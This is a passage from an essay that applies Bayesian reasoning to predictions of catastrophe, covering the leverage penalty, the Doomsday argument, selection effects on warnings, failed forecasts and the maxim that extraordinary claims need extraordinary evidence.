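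*Pascal's Muggle* therefore combines the two penalties. If the shortest description of a scenario affecting N people takes L bits, its prior is about 2^−L × 1/N, and it contributes about 2^−L to the expected value. Those contributions can't add up to more than 1.

For the expected value to be finite, N × p(N) must approach zero as N grows, but the decline can begin at any point, so this condition does not determine how probable any particular scenario is. Someone could assign a 50% probability to a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people alive and still have a finite expected value, as long as the probabilities of larger losses fell fast enough.

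Wanting a finite answer isn't evidence about the world either. One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* called the penalty a patch between a theory of decisions and a theory of knowledge, at least one of which must be wrong. Capping the value of any outcome would also make expected values finite, without changing any probabilities. Hanson's counting argument is a better reason for the penalty, because it would apply even if nobody cared about expected value.

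### Deciding a fate and sharing it

The counting argument applies to "I can decide the fate of N people" but not to "N people will die", because it depends on how many of the people involved are in the position described. If one person holds a button that will save or kill N people, a random person involved has about a 1/N chance of being the one who holds it. If an asteroid is about to kill all N people involved, a random one of them is certain to be a victim.

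Yudkowsky made a similar point in the discussion of *Pascal's Mugging*. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to calculate whether it could ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't skip the calculation on the grounds that such a disaster would kill too many people to be probable.

When someone says that humanity will die out unless they personally prevent it, the penalty is a reason to doubt that so much depends on them, but not a reason to doubt the danger. If anything, the danger is worse if they can't prevent it.

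One complication is that ordinary facts about the world can imply that we have leverage, as the dark energy equations did. Yudkowsky's claim that looking around a room provides 226 bits of evidence has the same problem. What we see can show that we are early humans rather than their distant descendants, but not whether those descendants will ever exist, because the room would look the same if humanity were about to die out. The penalty doesn't apply to early extinction, which would give us no unusual influence. Someone who starts with equal probabilities for a vast future and early extinction, and then applies the penalty, will therefore still think extinction almost certain after looking around the room.

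### The Doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter reached a similar conclusion in the 1980s without mentioning leverage, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it in his book *The End of the World* (1996). Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* introduces the argument with a row of 100 numbered cubicles. Someone tosses a fair coin and puts a person in every cubicle if it lands heads, but only in the first ten if it lands tails. You wake up in a cubicle and find that it is number 7. If you reason as if you were a random member of the group, the chance of getting number 7 was 1/100 with heads and 1/10 with tails. The likelihood ratio is 10 in favour of tails, so the probability of tails is 10/11, or about 91%.

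Now suppose that the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that both totals are equally probable before we consider our place in history. About 60 billion people were born before you, according to the primer, though demographers now put the figure closer to 117 billion. The exact number doesn't matter as long as it is below both totals. If you were equally likely to be any human, the probability of having your particular birth rank r was 1/N for a total of N. The odds are therefore

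(1 / 200 billion) / (1 / 200 trillion) = 1,000

in favour of the smaller total, whose probability rises from 50% to 99.9%. If we start from 5%, as the primer does, the result is about 98%.

This is the bigness heuristic in reverse. It treats a long and populous future as improbable because it is large, which makes early extinction more probable.

But the argument is about how many people will ever live, not when humanity will end. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, the total would take more than 600 years to rise from 117 billion to 200 billion. The result also depends on considering only two possible totals. If we instead spread our belief evenly over the logarithm of N, then after allowing for birth rank, the probability that the total will exceed k times the number born so far is 1/k. This gives a 95% chance that the total will be below about 2.3 trillion, which humanity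 would take about 17,000 years to reach at the present birth rate.

Schwarz complains in *Reasoning about doom* that the usual versions have so many problems that they are hard to use for teaching the more general question of how probable it is, a priori, that one is a particular person at a particular time. One version he quotes uses an early total of 100 billion, which the demographers' estimate already rules out.

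### Is anyone a random human?

The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers. A good argument for it is that if every human who ever lives bets that the total number of humans will be less than 20 times their own birth rank, about 95% of them will win, however long humanity lasts.

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), the statistician Radford Neal considers the Doomsday argument absurd, mainly because its result depends on an arbitrary choice of group, or reference class. It isn't clear whether the group should include earlier species of *Homo*, or descendants with computers in their brains. If it excludes those descendants, the argument may have no bearing on whether they will settle the galaxy. If we sample communities that share ideas instead of individuals, the argument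 can even favour a large future, because a galactic civilisation might stay in contact and count as one community, whereas a collapse would leave many.

Neal also applies the Doomsday argument's reasoning to altitude. Suppose you live in a Himalayan village of about 100 people, which visitors tell you is the highest in the world. You think the world's population is equally likely to be a few million or a few billion. A random person is a thousand times less likely to live in the highest village if there are billions of people than if there are millions, so by this reasoning you should become almost certain that there are only millions. A defender of the argument could say that the villagers are unlucky, since the same reasoning would serve most people well. But the villagers know where they live, just as we know roughly when we were born, so how well the reasoning serves most people is irrelevant.

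The 95% success rate is an average over people of every birth rank. Suppose 200 billion humans will live on each of 1,000 planets, and 200 trillion on each of another 1,000. Every planet will have a 117-billionth human, who has the same rank as us. If all 2,000 conclude that they are almost certainly on a planet with the smaller total, half will be wrong.

Neal's solution gives the same answer for a single planet. He thinks we should use everything we remember, but only as evidence that somebody with those memories exists. A person with your memories and birth rank is equally likely to exist whether 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will live, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. Neal argues that the further fact that this person is you would add something only if people had an "essence" separate from their memories, and he sees no need for one.

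The self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence that there are many observers, also cancels the argument. It multiplies the odds favoring the larger total over the smaller one by 1,000, and your birth rank then brings them back to where they began. Bostrom objects with the case of the presumptuous philosopher. Two theories of the universe fit the evidence equally well, but one implies ten trillion intelligent species and the other only ten. The philosopher prefers the first by a trillion to one and would dismiss almost any experiment against it, because an experimental error is more probable than the second theory. Neal's method has similar results. He defends them when the theories disagree about how common intelligent life is in a universe of a given size, but thinks we can't draw clear conclusions when they disagree about the size of the universe.

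The primer mentions another possible reply. If there are many alien civilisations and we treat ourselves as a random sample from all intelligent beings, we are more likely to belong to a populous species, which exactly offsets the effect of our low birth rank. Neal points out that this works only if we already know how long intelligent species tend to last. If we don't, being early in our own species is evidence that most intelligent species go extinct early.

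Rejecting the Doomsday argument in these ways also weakens the leverage penalty. Under the self-indication assumption, a world with N people becomes N times as probable, which cancels the 1/N chance of being the person who decides. Neal's method has the same effect for a claim about 10^50 lives, because someone with your memories of the alley is about as likely to exist whether or not the mugger is lying. The method doesn't straightforwardly apply to a googolplex people, since among so many there would probably be others with exactly your memories. So someone who relies on the 1/N chance to dismiss the mugger needs a different reason to reject the Doomsday argument. Yudkowsky worried in *Pascal's Muggle* that his proposal might have crazy implications for problems of this kind, and he later edited the post to call the question "wide-open".

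## What it shows that someone predicts a catastrophe

The mugger's victim has little evidence except the mugger's word. Most people who hear that humanity is in danger are in a similar position, since they can't examine the virus, the asteroid or the AI system. Their evidence is that somebody predicted a catastrophe, and this evidence is weaker the more often people make such predictions when no catastrophe is coming.

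Suppose people would warn of a certain disaster with probability 0.9 if it were coming and 0.3 if it were not. Hearing the warning should then triple a listener's odds that the disaster is coming, for example from 1:1000 to 3:1000, or about 0.3%. If people would give the warning with probability 0.9 in either case, the listener's odds should stay the same, as they should when a campaigner predicts every year that a dam will fail.

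Many alarming claims probably have a ratio close to 1. A frightening headline sells newspapers, a leader who announces the end of the world attracts followers, and people forward warnings to their friends just in case. All of this works about as well for false warnings as for true ones.

A warning lowers the odds of a danger below the prior only if people are more likely to give it when there is no danger. A chain letter about poisoned tap water might be an example. If the water were poisoned, people would hear about it from the water company, and few would forward an anonymous letter. If the letter is twice as likely to reach you when the water is fine as when it is poisoned, it halves the odds that the water is poisoned. But there has to be a special reason for such a difference, and the fact that alarming claims spread easily isn't one.

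### How selection weakens a warning

*Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* advises people to update on having observed a statement, rather than on the statement itself. The alternative to observing a warning is usually silence, because hardly anyone announces that a disaster isn't coming. If the probability of a warning is 0.9 when a disaster is coming and 0.3 when it isn't, silence would cut the odds of disaster to a seventh of what they were. If the probability is 0.9 either way, neither a warning nor silence changes the odds.

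Selection can make a warning worthless even if everyone involved is honest and competent. Suppose each person who studies a possible danger independently has a 50% chance of becoming alarmed if it is real and a 1% chance if it isn't. Everyone who becomes alarmed says so publicly, but the listener learns only that at least one person has given a warning.

| People who study the danger | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Likelihood ratio |
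|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 99.996% | 1.0 |

A person's warning is strong evidence of danger if she is the only one who looked into it, but almost no evidence if a thousand people did, because at least one of them was bound to give that warning even if the danger weren't real. The listener can get better evidence by finding out how many of the thousand are alarmed, which should be about 500 if the danger is real and about ten if it isn't.

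This helps with the disagreement on LessWrong about when to be suspicious. The respondent reserved suspicion for adversarial settings. The third commenter objected to treating this as all or nothing, arguing that it is almost always plausible that a belief has been through some selection, so the question is how much. The table supports the commenter, since the ratio falls gradually, with no point at which selection begins. But the respondent was right that selection is sometimes too weak to matter. If you pick an engineer yourself and ask her about your dam, she deserves about as much trust if she predicts a flood as if she predicts a leak.

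The size of a claim is relevant here because people have more reason to repeat a large claim than a dull one. But size is only a rough guide to how well a claim spreads, since celebrity gossip concerns small matters and spreads extremely well. Reassuring claims go through selection too, since a company has a reason to call its product safe whether or not it is. Someone who discounts only alarming claims will end up with opinions that suit those who profit when the public is not worried.

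The quality of the argument can also be evidence. Econlib advises readers of an article that argues for a claim to ask whether its evidence is stronger or weaker than they would have expected. If it is weaker, they should believe the claim less than before. Suppose an advocate has an 80% chance of having a strong argument if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, and otherwise uses a weak one. A strong argument then multiplies the odds of the claim by four, which raises a reader's probability from 10% to about 31%, and a weak one divides the odds by four, which lowers it from 10% to about 3%.

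*Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* uses similar reasoning to explain the backfire effect, in which people who hear arguments against their view come to hold it more strongly. This can be rational if the listener assumes that opponents have chosen their best argument, because a mediocre one then suggests that the rest are worse. Psychologists usually regard the effect as irrational.

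That assumption often fails. A friend who forwards an article about the end of the world probably hasn't compared it with the alternatives. Popular claims attract many bad arguments even when the claims are true, so a bad argument from a random supporter is very weak evidence against a claim. It would be stronger evidence if it were the best argument the leading expert on a danger could offer after years of preparing a case.

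### Gao's defence against persuasive errors

Gao distrusted big claims partly because people are poor at judging arguments. In another LessWrong post he described ideas that people very readily believe and pass on. Their flaws are so hard to find that even clever people can fall for them, noticing only that the arguments seem compelling. He suggested imagining that an oracle has told you there is a magic phrase you can't distinguish from a very compelling argument. You might then hesitate when somebody makes a brilliant case for giving them all your money. He also warned that anyone who never accepts a compelling argument will miss new ideas that deserve attention.

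In *leogao's Shortform*, Gao describes talking to a vegan campaigner who said he had had thousands of such conversations and had an answer to practically everything. Gao realised that this was probably true but didn't make the campaigner right. Gao himself had once had a reply to every objection and no idea why people remained unconvinced, and he later found out that he was wrong. He guesses that with enough preparation a person could learn to defend any false belief this well.

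Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, came to a similar view by reading pseudohistory. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he recalls that Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth when he read other cranks, who were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky but whose theories contradicted one another. Noah's flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field, and that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, the correct response is to keep one's prior.

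Alexander had in effect measured a likelihood ratio. If ten incompatible theories all look practically proven, at least nine of them are false, so looking proven is poor evidence of truth. The same test is harder to apply to predictions of catastrophe, because a pandemic and an asteroid impact could both happen. People have to wait for the predicted dates to pass to find out which predictions were false.

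He then says that he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that a new theory of the Bronze Age might be right, which goes further than his own reasoning allows. Someone who keeps a prior of 1% still thinks there is a 1% chance. The difference between 1% and zero hardly matters for a theory about the Bronze Age, but most people would want to know about a 1% chance of human extinction.

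Some of Gao's readers doubted that anyone is so helpless. One said that no argument brainwashes everyone who reads it sincerely, and that taking an idea seriously includes investigating the arguments against it. Another thought cults keep their members through belonging and a sense of importance, and that logic plays little part. If so, distrusting arguments offers little protection against cults.

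Another reader asked whether people who take ideas seriously are fooled more often, or just by different ideas. People who refuse to listen to arguments still have beliefs, which they absorbed from parents, neighbours and newspapers, and those beliefs had to spread too. Alexander makes the same point in passing when he says that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. Refusing to change one's mind is therefore safe only if one's existing beliefs happen to be right.

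These objections don't defeat Gao's other argument, that people can't check everything. He thinks he could refute flat-earthers completely, but that doing so would waste his time. He also accepts that someone who always says "nothing ever happens" will miss the few things that matter.

### What a costly signal can show

Gao proposes that speakers overcome this suspicion by giving costly signals, actions that are harder or more expensive for a dishonest person than for an honest one. For example, someone might publish the best evidence against their own view or bet their own money on a prediction with a set date.

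Suppose an honest speaker would predict disaster with probability 0.9 if it were coming and 0.3 if not, while a manipulator would predict it with probability 0.9 either way. If the listener thinks the speaker is equally likely to be honest or a manipulator, the average probability of the prediction is 0.9 if disaster is coming and 0.6 if not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the speaker then does something that honest people do ten times as often as manipulators, the odds of honesty rise to 10:1 and the likelihood ratio of the prediction to about 2.5. Even certainty that the speaker is honest would raise it only to 3, because honest people also make mistakes. Gao himself says that credible honesty is necessary but not sufficient.

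Sacrifice can therefore be misleading. Many followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and some left their crops to rot in the fields. This great sacrifice showed that they were sincere.

Confidence is much easier to display. *Controlling for a Thinker's Big Idea* describes studies in which participants could earn money by convincing others that they had done well on an intelligence test. They tended to be overconfident, which made them significantly more persuasive. Sounding certain gives listeners little reason to believe a speaker, whether the speaker predicts catastrophe or says there is nothing to worry about.

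### Who is left at the end of a long argument

The economist Philip Trammell has pointed out a problem with relying on the opinions of people who have studied an argument in depth. People who find the first part unconvincing usually stop there, so those who hear the rest are mostly people who were already partly persuaded. After a few rounds of this filtering, nearly everyone who knows the argument well believes it, even if most people would have rejected it after hearing it in full.

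Suppose an argument has ten steps, and at each step a listener has a 10% chance of rejecting it and walking away. Out of 1,000 listeners, about 349 accept all ten steps. About 100 leave at the first step, 90 at the second, and fewer at each later step, down to 39 at the tenth. Although almost two thirds of the listeners rejected the argument, the believers can truthfully say that everybody who heard all of it agreed with it, and that nine out of ten people who considered any given step found it convincing.

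Trammell's examples were the claim that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money and the claim that Sikhism is true. The pattern is the same whether the conclusion is true or false, so agreement among people who know the argument well is weaker evidence than it seems. The doubters are no better a sample, because most of them stopped engaging before they heard the reply to their objection. A fairer test would be to pay randomly chosen people to study the whole argument.

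The lack of published rebuttals is also weak evidence. A participant in a discussion of Trammell's argument noted that a movement with an off-putting early stage will face fewer objections to its later claims, because the likely critics have left. The participant compared this to scam emails that promise a share of a Nigerian fortune. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2012 that scammers choose this implausible story deliberately, so that only the most gullible people reply and they don't waste time on others. A movement can gradually lose its skeptics in a similar way without anyone intending it.

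### The record of failed predictions

People who doubt a new prediction of catastrophe often point to old ones that failed. The end that Miller's followers expected did not come. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century humanity would be extinct, reduced to barbarism or united under one government.

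Alexander once wrote an exasperated reply to people who use such cases against fears about AI, after reading an online thread about people who had once been afraid of coffee. He said everybody already knew that at least one feared thing had turned out to be harmless, so another example proves nothing. People have also worried too little about some things, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Anyone who argues from the pattern has to show that worrying too much is more common than worrying too little, and he doubts that anyone has done so.

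He admits that people on his own side do the same thing. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The AI researcher Stuart Russell tells this story to warn against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. In both cases, the speaker chose the example because its ending supported the speaker's point, so it is about as weak as evidence as a warning that somebody among a thousand people was bound to give.

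A proper count would be better evidence, but it needs rules about what to include. It should group predictions made by similar methods, because Miller's failure is a good reason to distrust dates calculated from the Bible but very little reason to distrust estimates of crop yields. It should also include only predictions whose dates have passed, which excludes most of the current ones about AI. And if a thousand preachers all predict that the world will end in 2000, their failure is evidence that each of them is unreliable, but it counts as only one observation about the world.

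Some predictions of catastrophe fail because people act on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons would destroy the ozone layer. From 1987 governments agreed to phase them out, and the worst damage never happened. This should not count as a false alarm. But anyone whose prediction fails can claim that people prevented the catastrophe, so one has to check what was predicted and what people did. Ehrlich had written that the famines would come in spite of any crash programme, which weakens the defence that new varieties of wheat and rice prevented them by greatly increasing harvests.

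Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the track record of such predictions can contain only failures. The track record for predictions of mass death is more informative because people survive to record the successes. For example, epidemiologists warned for years of a new pandemic before COVID-19.

Finally, people in different fields have different incentives to warn. One computer security professional has described how colleagues forget the warnings that came to nothing but give credit for the ones that came true, which encourages people to list everything that could go wrong. In fields where false alarms are embarrassing, we should expect people to give too few warnings. How often warnings have come true in one kind of field is therefore a poor guide to how often they will in the other.

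The record of a particular speaker avoids some of these problems. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* accepts that Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk more than anyone else and developed many of the early arguments. It then presents evidence that at each stage of his career he made a dramatic prediction that seems overconfident. These predictions are more relevant to his current estimates than the failures of Miller or Ehrlich, but they are a small sample that a critic selected. The author later wrote that a second version would either drop the overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

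### When repeated warnings fail

If someone warns that a catastrophe has a low probability, the fact that it doesn't happen doesn't show that the warning was wrong. In one retelling of Aesop's fable, the boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers find no wolf and call him an alarmist. After a second warning and still no wolf, they stay in bed on the third day, and the wolf eats them.

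If the boy gives ten separate warnings and is exactly right to say 5% each time, the probability that no wolf comes on any of the ten occasions is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

So ten false alarms in a row are the most likely result even for a perfect forecaster. Suppose a villager starts out 50% confident that the boy is right about the 5% and 50% confident that there are no wolves. After ten false alarms, the probability that the boy is right has fallen only to 37%. It would take 59 false alarms to produce odds of 20:1 against him. If he had said 50% each time, ten false alarms would have produced odds of 1,024:1 against him.

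Both calculations assume that the ten warnings are independent. If they all depend on a single fact, such as whether any wolves live in the forest, they may all come true or all fail. In the extreme case, where no other outcome is possible, the chance that all ten fail is 95%, and the false alarms are even weaker evidence about the boy.

A long enough record can prove a forecaster wrong even if he always says 5%, though a single warning can't. If he gives 200 independent warnings at 5%, about ten should come true, and the probability that none do is about 0.004%. This doesn't help directly with a catastrophe that could happen only once, but we can check whether the same forecaster's 5% warnings about smaller matters come true about one time in twenty.

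Alexander does a similar calculation in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. Some people feared that Russia would use nuclear weapons if the United States sent certain weapons to Ukraine. The United States sent several kinds, Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike, and commentators said the fear had been discredited. Suppose that on one theory each new kind of weapon brings a 2% chance of a nuclear strike, and on the other it brings no chance. If the two theories start out equally likely, then after three kinds of weapon and no strike, the first still has a 48.5% probability.

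He thinks some failed warnings should count against the person who made them. He imagines a woman who says before every election that the winners will abolish democracy. Suppose you think the chance is practically zero and she says 90%. You consider her as likely to be right as you are, so you settle on 45%. If her figure were right, the chance of three safe elections in a row would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand. After three safe elections, the probability that she is right is therefore about 0.1%, and your estimate drops to 0.1% of 90%, or 0.09%. If she had said 2%, you would have lost very little confidence in her.

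Alexander also distinguishes dangers that stay constant from dangers that build up. In his example, a patient insists on taking an experimental drug. The doctor warns against 100 mg, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and each dose turns out to be safe. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

The doctor's warnings could all have been reasonable. Suppose the doctor believes the lethal dose is between 50 and 5,000 mg, with probability spread evenly over its logarithm. The first dose then has a 15% chance of killing the patient. After each safe dose, the doctor can rule out every amount up to that one, and the chances for the next three doses are 23%, 23% and 30%. The fourth dose is twice as likely to kill as the first, even though the first three were safe. Before the experiment, there was a 50% chance that those three would all be safe.

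Alexander puts AI in the same category as the drug. Its capabilities keep growing, so he would be surprised if it never became dangerous, and warnings about earlier systems that proved safe were like the warning about 100 mg. This is a good answer to people who treat those warnings as refuted, but it gives less support to predictions of extinction. Every drug is lethal at some dose, and it is reasonable to think AI becomes dangerous at some level of capability. The claim that it kills everyone at some level is much stronger and needs its own argument. Until someone supplies one, predictions of extinction from AI fall somewhere between the doctor's warnings and the election warnings.

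### Experiments on severity and perceived danger

If the severity of an event reliably raised, or reliably lowered, people's estimates of its probability, listeners could correct for the bias. But experiments have found effects in more than one direction.

Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn (2009) showed participants an unambiguous display of an event's probability and asked them to estimate it. When someone could control the event, participants gave higher estimates for extremely bad outcomes than for roughly neutral ones. The researchers proposed that participants were allowing for the fact that underestimating a serious danger is usually worse than overestimating it. They did not conclude that badness distorts people's sense of probability.

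Suppose, for example, you think the true probability of a disaster is somewhere between 1% and 5%, with every value equally likely. If overestimates and underestimates are equally bad per percentage point of error, the best single estimate is 3%. If underestimates are nine times as bad, the best estimate is 4.6%, which has a 90% chance of being at least as high as the true probability. Your belief is the same in both cases, but the second estimate includes a safety margin.

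Some published estimates of catastrophe may include a margin of this kind. A sceptic can reasonably ask a forecaster for the estimate without the margin, and forecasters who want people to trust their estimates should keep them separate from advice about what to do. But the experiment used a simple display, so it can't show how much of anyone's estimate of human extinction is margin.

Lauren Eskreis-Winkler, Luiza Tanoue Troncoso Peres and Ayelet Fishbach found that a problem can seem less dangerous when people learn how widespread it is. Kellogg Insight's *Why Big Problems Can Feel Small* (2025) describes several of their studies. In one, more than 300 Chicago residents read about a building that broke safety rules, a toddler who had missed routine vaccinations, or a restaurant that had failed a health inspection. They rated the likelihood of harm from 1 to 100, then rated it again after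 learning how common the problem was, for example that inspectors had cited over 10,000 buildings in the city. The ratings fell for all three problems.

People with relevant expertise also judged a problem less harmful after learning that it was common. About 120 employees at a pharmaceutical conference estimated how likely a patient was to end up in hospital after failing to take medication as prescribed. Their estimates fell after they saw advertisements saying that 75% of patients fail to do so. *The Big Problem Paradox* (2025) reports the same effect for drunk driving, adultery and a gene mutation linked to breast cancer.

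The researchers also paid some participants for accurate answers and still found the effect. According to the paper's online supplement, an unpaid version of the study about the gene mutation gave a similar result. This suggests that the unpaid participants weren't just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

The proposed explanation is that people are optimistic and assume that if a common problem were serious, somebody would have dealt with it. In a study of 200 people, those who learned that certain chemicals were common in tap water were more likely to think that a family who drank them would stay healthy and that the government had tested the water. Another study, with over 100 participants, compared a family in a rich neighbourhood with one in a poor neighbourhood, where people expect less protection. Kellogg Insight says the effect was weaker for the poor neighbourhood,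 while Chicago Booth's *The Big Problem Paradox* says it disappeared. Either result is consistent with optimism being part of the explanation, but only the second would suggest that it is the whole explanation.

The participants' reasoning is sometimes sound. Suppose you know that unsafe buildings injure about 100 people a year in your city. If you thought there were 1,000 such buildings and then learn that there are 10,000, your estimate of yearly injuries should fall from one for every ten buildings to one for every hundred. This inference depends on already knowing the total harm, so it fails when the harm has yet to appear, as with a chemical that causes cancer after 30 years.

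In these studies, participants who learned that over nine million American adults have chest pain each year thought a friend's chest pain was less dangerous and felt less motivated to get help. When there was money for only one of two girls' operations, participants preferred to fund the girl whose condition was rare. "Big" here meant common, so the studies don't directly test how people react to a prediction of something unprecedented. Still, a campaigner who wants people to worry about a danger may do better to explain what it would do to each person than to emphasise how many people it would affect.

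When a danger is only a few years old, sceptics can't safely assume that somebody would have dealt with it if it were serious, because nobody has had much time to do so. The same assumption is sensible for restaurant kitchens, which inspectors have visited for generations.

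## How much evidence an extraordinary claim needs

People who doubt a prediction of catastrophe often reply that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, a maxim that the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous. The maxim restates the bigness heuristic if "extraordinary" means "enormous in its consequences". If it means "very improbable to begin with", the maxim follows from Bayes' rule, regardless of the claim's size. But people who accept this second reading can still disagree by a factor of hundreds about how improbable a particular catastrophe is.

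### From Hume's miracles to Bayes' rule

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that nobody should believe testimony about a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the miracle. The listener has to compare two unlikely possibilities. Either the event happened and the witness reported it, or it didn't happen and the witness reported it anyway.

Suppose the prior odds that a dead man came back to life are one to a billion, and that an honest and sober witness would wrongly report such a thing only once in 100,000 cases. The report then has a likelihood ratio of at most 100,000, which raises the odds to at most one to 10,000, so even a witness this reliable is almost certainly mistaken.

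Richard Price, the minister who published Thomas Bayes's work on probability after Bayes's death, objected that people rightly believe reports of very improbable events all the time. One of his examples was a newspaper report of a lottery result. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and a newspaper that prints the right number 99% of the time reports that ticket 4,312 has won. The prior odds that this ticket won were 1:999,999. But if another ticket had won, the newspaper would have had to make a mistake and also print 4,312 rather than any other wrong number. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 99 million, and the odds that ticket 4,312 really won are 99:1.

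Now suppose the only evidence is that the owner of ticket 4,312 claims to have won, and that 1% of losing ticket-holders would tell this lie. The event and its prior are the same as before, but the likelihood ratio is only about 100, so the odds that he won are 1:10,000 and he is probably lying. For the maxim to hold, "extraordinary evidence" must mean evidence that would hardly ever turn up if the claim were false, which can include a line of small print in a newspaper.

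### Deep and shallow regularities

Hume also discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly, since he had never been anywhere cold. But the prince had presumably seen melted butter harden. If he had generalised about what liquids do when they cool, instead of about water in his own country, frost would have seemed much less strange.

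Arbital's *Extraordinary claims*, from a reference website that Yudkowsky helped to start, turns this difference into a test. A claim is extraordinary if it breaks a deep causal regularity, rather than just a surface one, or if it includes complicated details that nothing yet supports. Important consequences, costly remedies and the number of people who already believe a claim don't make it extraordinary.

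For example, someone assessing global warming before looking at any temperature records could have reasoned that carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs infrared radiation, so adding enough of it to the air should trap heat and warm the Earth. A sceptic might answer that the average summer temperature in the imaginary country of Fredonia has never gone above 30°C. Both are generalisations from experience, but the one about carbon dioxide deserves more weight because physicists can measure the molecule's behaviour very precisely, and it varies far less than the weather. It is also nearer the start of the causal chain, since the way carbon dioxide absorbs infrared can affect Fredonia's summers but isn't affected by them.

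Arbital adds that the claim could still be wrong, for example if plants grew faster and absorbed the extra gas. But anyone who predicted this would be relying on a fact that nobody had yet established, so their prediction would be the more extraordinary of the two.

This is a good way to decide whether carbon dioxide warms the planet, but it helps less in deciding by how much. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by a little over 1°C if nothing else changed. But water vapour, clouds and ice would change too, and in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the likely total at between 2.5°C and 4°C. An argument that warming will destroy civilisation starts from ordinary physics, but its extraordinary conclusion also depends on claims about harvests, migration and war, where no regularity is nearly as reliable as the absorption of infrared light.

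For many predictions of catastrophe, it isn't obvious which regularity is more fundamental. When the predicted catastrophe has a new cause, humanity's record of survival is weak evidence against it, like the record of Fredonia's summers. That record is much better evidence about asteroids, because the process that brings them toward Earth has hardly changed. An argument that AI will kill everyone doesn't start from anything researchers have measured as precisely as the properties of carbon dioxide.

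Arbital also distinguishes improbable claims from claims that deserve careful checking. A stranger who offers to rent you his apartment in New York might be running a scam, so you should want better evidence than his word. But plenty of people own apartments in New York, so ordinary evidence such as a title deed is enough. Someone buying a house in San Francisco might pay for a title check because millions of dollars are at stake, even though it isn't strange for somebody to own a house there.

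People tend to forget that ordinary claims need only ordinary evidence when a claim is unwelcome. Arbital's *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* gives the example of a manager who reports that a new employee can't get his work done, to a listener who likes the employee, recommended hiring him, and so wants more proof. About one new employee in five turns out badly, which is odds of 1:4, and the manager's report has a likelihood ratio of about 10. Multiplying the two gives odds of 10:4, or a 71% chance that this employee has turned out badly. A reader objected that acting as though anything above 50% were true can still be unwise, since nobody should casually open a box that has a 90% chance of containing ten dollars and a 10% chance of containing a letter bomb. That is a fair warning about how to act on a probability, but it doesn't change how probable the manager's claim is.

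### How common strong evidence is

In the forum post *Strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu argues that people come across extraordinary evidence every day. Someone once asked him his name, and he guesses that after hearing his answer they would have accepted a bet at 20:1 that his driving licence said "Mark Xu". The prior odds that a person has this name are at best one to a million, so his answer had a likelihood ratio of about 20 million, or 24 bits.

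As with the lottery report, the introduction is strong evidence because a person with another name could give a false one but would hardly ever pick "Mark Xu". One reader pointed out that he would be much more suspicious if the stranger had introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, because a joker might choose that name.

Xu's other examples are less convincing. He supposes that only the top 1% of stock market traders make a profit, and suggests that 200:1 evidence that someone is among them might be easy to get. Evidence of 99:1 would be enough for even odds. Satvik Beri replied that even an excellent year isn't strong evidence, because markets stay in the same pattern for long periods and a strategy that suits one pattern may be mediocre in the next. According to Beri, studies of hedge funds have found that five years of good results don't predict the year after.

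Marcello Herreshoff, another participant in the discussion, proposed an explanation for the difference. Very large likelihood ratios are common when evidence makes an improbable idea worth considering, but much less common when it has to make a plausible idea nearly certain. Suppose one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forgery of somebody else's licence. Seeing a licence can then raise the probability that this is Mark Xu from one in a million to about 99.9%, but looking at it again won't raise it further, because the forgery would look the same.

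Evidence about a predicted disaster can be as strong as Xu's introduction. In February 2025 NASA put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1%. Within a week, new observations of its orbit had reduced that to 0.004%, a likelihood ratio of about 800 against an impact. So the maxim still leaves room to argue for a catastrophe with a low prior. Good telescope observations could overcome a prior of one in a million, but it is a serious obstacle when the evidence is an argument, because people can usually construct a fairly persuasive argument for a false conclusion too.

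### Are 95% and 5% equally extreme?

The debating move that started the LessWrong exchange treats a 5% chance of doom and a 95% chance as equally overconfident. The two figures are equally far from even odds, and under the usual scoring rules, someone who says 95% loses as much if doom doesn't happen as someone who says 5% loses if it does.

But the evidence needed to reach either figure depends on the prior. If the prior is 1%, the odds start at 1:99. Reaching 5% then takes a likelihood ratio of 99/19, or about 5, and reaching 95% takes one of 99 × 19, or about 1,900. The table gives the same calculation for other priors.

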